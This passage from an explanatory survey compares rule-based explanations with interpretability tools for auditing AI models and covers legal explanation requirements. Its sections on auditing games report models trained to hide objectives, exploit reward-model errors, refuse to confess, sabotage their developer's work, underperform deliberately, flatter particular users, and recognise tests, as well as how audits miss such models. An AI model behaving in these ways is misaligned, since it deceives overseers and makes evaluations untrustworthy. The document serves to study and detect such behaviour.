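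Rewording a prompt can also change the descriptions of its activations. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) studies sparse autoencoders and similar stand-ins for parts of five small language models. In its example, a request about cultivating a pathogen activates features related to pathogens. After a slight rewording, the strongest features concern workplace culture, and an auditor who relied on them would let the request through.

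Ladner and Althoff searched for rewordings that changed the 20 strongest features as much as possible. In the worst layer of each model, replacing one word with a synonym left about 8 to 16 of the 20 in place, and rephrasing the whole sentence left about 2 to 11. Some of this instability comes from the models themselves, since replacing a single word changed GPT-2's prediction of the next word 21% of the time.

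They also adapted the verifiers that prove rules for neural networks. For a layer of GPT-2, the verifier can prove an upper limit on how far the stand-in's output differs from the real layer's when someone replaces words with synonyms. Retraining one stand-in to lower this limit reduced it by about 90%. Even then, the verifier could guarantee only that two or three of the 20 strongest features would stay. The method works on one layer at a time and cannot yet handle a whole model.

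Internal evidence may be essential when a model can detect that it is being tested, because its behaviour in the test is then a poor guide to its behaviour in use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that Claude was treating the situation as a test in 16% of cases in one coding evaluation, although its written answers never mentioned this. The figure was 26% on a set of standard programming problems and below 1% in real conversations.

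Nobody can check these figures against the truth, but Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tested them indirectly in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The signs generally became rarer when they made the test prompts more realistic, and more common when they altered the activations to suggest a test. The researchers recommend using the figures to compare evaluations, not as the probability that a model has recognised a test. An ordinary rule about inputs could not provide this evidence, because "the model is treating this as a test" is not a feature of the input.

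### Finding behaviour that nobody has looked for

Researchers use auditing games to measure how well auditors find unknown problems. One group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and a second group tries to find the behaviour without being told what it is.

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game with a model with a hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit errors in its reward model, the program that scores answers during training. Its training data included documents about an invented study that listed 52 such errors, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Three of four human teams discovered the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

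*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a 2025 post from Anthropic, describes a repeat of the game with AI agents as auditors. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Besides chatting with the model, the agents could use interpretability tools and search its training data, both of which were key to winning.

The contributions of those two are hard to separate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's own training data, but failed with one trained without the invented documents. The first autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as a complicated way to search the training data.

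Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed this help in their version of the game. Their natural-language autoencoder consists of two copies of the audited model. One turns an activation into a description, the other reconstructs the activation from that description, and both are trained to bring the reconstruction closer to the original. The autoencoder's training text did not contain the invented documents, but the copies retained what the audited model had learned from those documents.

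Without access to the training data, agents with this tool found the hidden objective between 12% and 15% of the time. Agents without the tool succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. This is the clearest evidence that reading a model's internals can reveal what querying misses, although agents with the tool still failed in at least 85% of runs. The tool did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours agents found, but it helped them see the common cause. When agents could search only the early training documents, they did well without the tool, and adding it gave no benefit.

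*AuditBench* is a broader test, with 56 versions of a Llama model and 14 hidden behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models not to admit to these behaviours, then had an AI agent investigate each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent could make ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as a success.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
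| Chat, and raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, and the model writing the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, and answers with a prescribed beginning | 51.6% |
| Chat, and summaries of conversations by another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, and activations altered to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

In the three most successful set-ups, a second language model wrote many varied prompts for the agent. When the agent had to write these prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than chat alone. The techniques don't require access to activations, but they do require control over the exact text that the model continues, which a public chat window does not provide.

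The effect of internal tools depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models. With the milder training against confessing, five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but the rate stayed at about 34% for models that had learned from example conversations. With the stronger training, internal tools lowered success by almost four percentage points for both groups. Honesty steering produced false confessions, which led agents to investigate problems that did not exist.

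Karvonen and colleagues suggest why internal tools do better in some of these games than in their own test. Training a model narrowly on one hidden behaviour leaves concepts in its activations that stand out because they are unrelated to the prompt. When a behaviour arises naturally, its cause is often something in the prompt itself, so the related concepts don't stand out.

Auditors can also improve greatly without access to a model's internals. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people tried to make a generative model fail in specified ways. With an AI assistant, 51 of 310 attempts succeeded (16.5%), compared with 11 of 248 without it (4.4%). But 35 of the 71 people never succeeded, with or without the assistant.

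In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's standard audit on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 conversations and a report on each model. The reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The conversations also contained evidence against the other two, but averaging obscured it. A researcher who read the most suspicious conversations classified all five models correctly within two hours. These saboteurs made no attempt to hide, so the test gives little evidence about how well the audit would catch models that do.

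Querying may not be enough to identify models that deliberately underperform on tests, as happened in a 2025 game that Sheshadri and colleagues cite.

None of these games used a program that searches for conjunctive rules, though such rules would describe some of the hidden behaviours well. One *AuditBench* model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. The rule "if the user works at Anthropic and asks for feedback, the answer is positive" describes this exactly, but a rule search would find it only if someone had already included the user's employer as a feature. When the agent could have the model write the user's messages, it found this behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the less resistant models. In many of those messages the user claimed to work at Anthropic, which gave the agent the idea. None of the tools for inspecting the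 model's internals helped.

### Giving a reason to the person affected

EU and US law both entitle some people to an explanation. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions based on most types of AI system that the Act lists as high-risk, including those used for credit scoring and some assessments of the risk of reoffending. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and they consider those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

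In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the principal reasons a lender gives for refusing credit, in the notice or on request, to be specific. Stating that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help. These notices concern credit, so they do not help a defendant whom a court has scored for bail.

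Neither law prescribes a method or a minimum precision, so a rule could form part of a valid explanation. One of Ribeiro and colleagues' loan anchors is "credit score at most 649, therefore bad loan". If a lender refused someone because of that prediction, the credit score would be a specific reason the applicant could understand and check.

Other anchors would be riskier to use because they may include a feature that the model did not use, which would make the reason in the notice inaccurate. The lender should therefore check that changing each feature in the rule can affect the model's answer. An abductive explanation avoids this problem, but it may have too many conditions for a notice and may omit the factor that lowered the applicant's score most. If a rule for a credit decision included race, it would be evidence of unlawful discrimination, not an acceptable reason.

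Under Article 86, a rule could help explain the main elements of a decision but not the system's role, such as whether an official could overrule it. Explaining that role requires a description of the procedure. Neither law requires an account of a network's internal units, and a list of neurons would mean nothing to most applicants. The organisation that has to explain the decision also may not have access to the model's internals.

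*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), written by staff at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposes four criteria for judging explanations in medical devices. An explanation should stay similar when the input changes slightly, agree with expert knowledge, match the model's internal mechanism and help people do their task. The paper also proposes a standard card that lists the cases in which the explanation method fails. These proposals are not legal requirements. A similar card for a rule could record its precision, its coverage and the inputs used to test it.

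### Access, cost and guarantees

| Method | Access needed | Cost in published tests | Example of a large model tested | What the result guarantees | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | Queries | Seconds to minutes per prediction | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Approximate precision on sampled inputs | Exceptions among inputs unlike the samples |
| Proven rules | The whole model | About a second for sets of trees, hours per image for larger networks | Image network, 17.2 million parameters | No exceptions in the stated input space | Too many conditions, or a wrong assumption about possible inputs |
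| Prompt experiments with CHIVE | Queries | $1 to $2 per behaviour, plus running the model | Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | Measured effect of the edits tried | Missing a cause that nobody tried |
| Natural-language autoencoders | Activations and weights | Training two copies of the model, then hundreds of tokens per activation | Claude Opus 4.6 | None | Invented details |
| Changing activations | Activations, and the ability to alter them | At least one run per change and input | Claude Opus 4.6 | Measured effect of the changes tried | Accepting one of several mechanisms that fit |

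Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that natural-language autoencoders often produce descriptions that are wrong in detail but right about the general theme. For example, the description of a text about a dynasty might mention a king who does not appear in it. Auditors can look for claims that recur across neighbouring words, which are more likely to be true. The descriptions also depend on the layer. An autoencoder for a later layer of the model with the hidden objective described individual habits but never mentioned the reward model.

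It would be a mistake to combine these different kinds of evidence into one number. Ralinirina and colleagues average an explanation's stability and its fidelity to get a "Trust Score". They measure fidelity by removing the features that the explanation ranks highest:

fidelity = 1 − |change in the model's output| / |original output|

They describe a value near 1 as a sign that these features matter to the model. But the formula gives 1 when removing them changes nothing, so an explanation listing irrelevant features would score best. An auditor who saw only the final Trust Score could not detect this.

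### The case for each approach and for using both

For a model that uses tabular features, rules are usually the better starting point. They need little or no access to the model, the person affected can read them, and anyone who can query the model can look for exceptions. If the model is a set of decision trees, an auditor can also prove that a rule holds or that a feature never matters. The main weakness of rules is that they can only express conditions someone has defined in advance.

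Mechanistic methods are more promising when the important condition is inside the model rather than visible in the input, such as a language model's inference about a person's race or signs that it is treating a conversation as a test. Without these methods, an auditor may have no way to investigate such a condition. But the methods depend on the developer's cooperation, and their results so far are too unreliable to use as evidence on their own.

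Internal tools can suggest a condition, which queries can then test. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. In one case, descriptions of its activations suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The question mentioned vodka, which could have been the cause, but the model still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The descriptions eventually led them to faulty training data in which the prompts, but not the answers, had been translated into English.

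An auditor might have found the cause of this behaviour without the internal tool. Karvonen and colleagues described it and three other behaviours from the same research to two older Claude models, and asked for the five most likely causes of each. For every behaviour, the cause the tool revealed was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Guessing several causes and testing each one with queries may therefore often take less work than building a tool to read activations. This approach works only if someone has already noticed the behaviour, and it would not have helped to find a hidden objective.

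Researchers can also combine the approaches by applying the methods that prove rules to claims about a model's internals. Ladner and Althoff do this for individual layers, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims to find circuits with provable guarantees. If such proofs become practical for whole language models, auditors could prove claims about internal mechanisms as they can now prove rules about small sets of trees.
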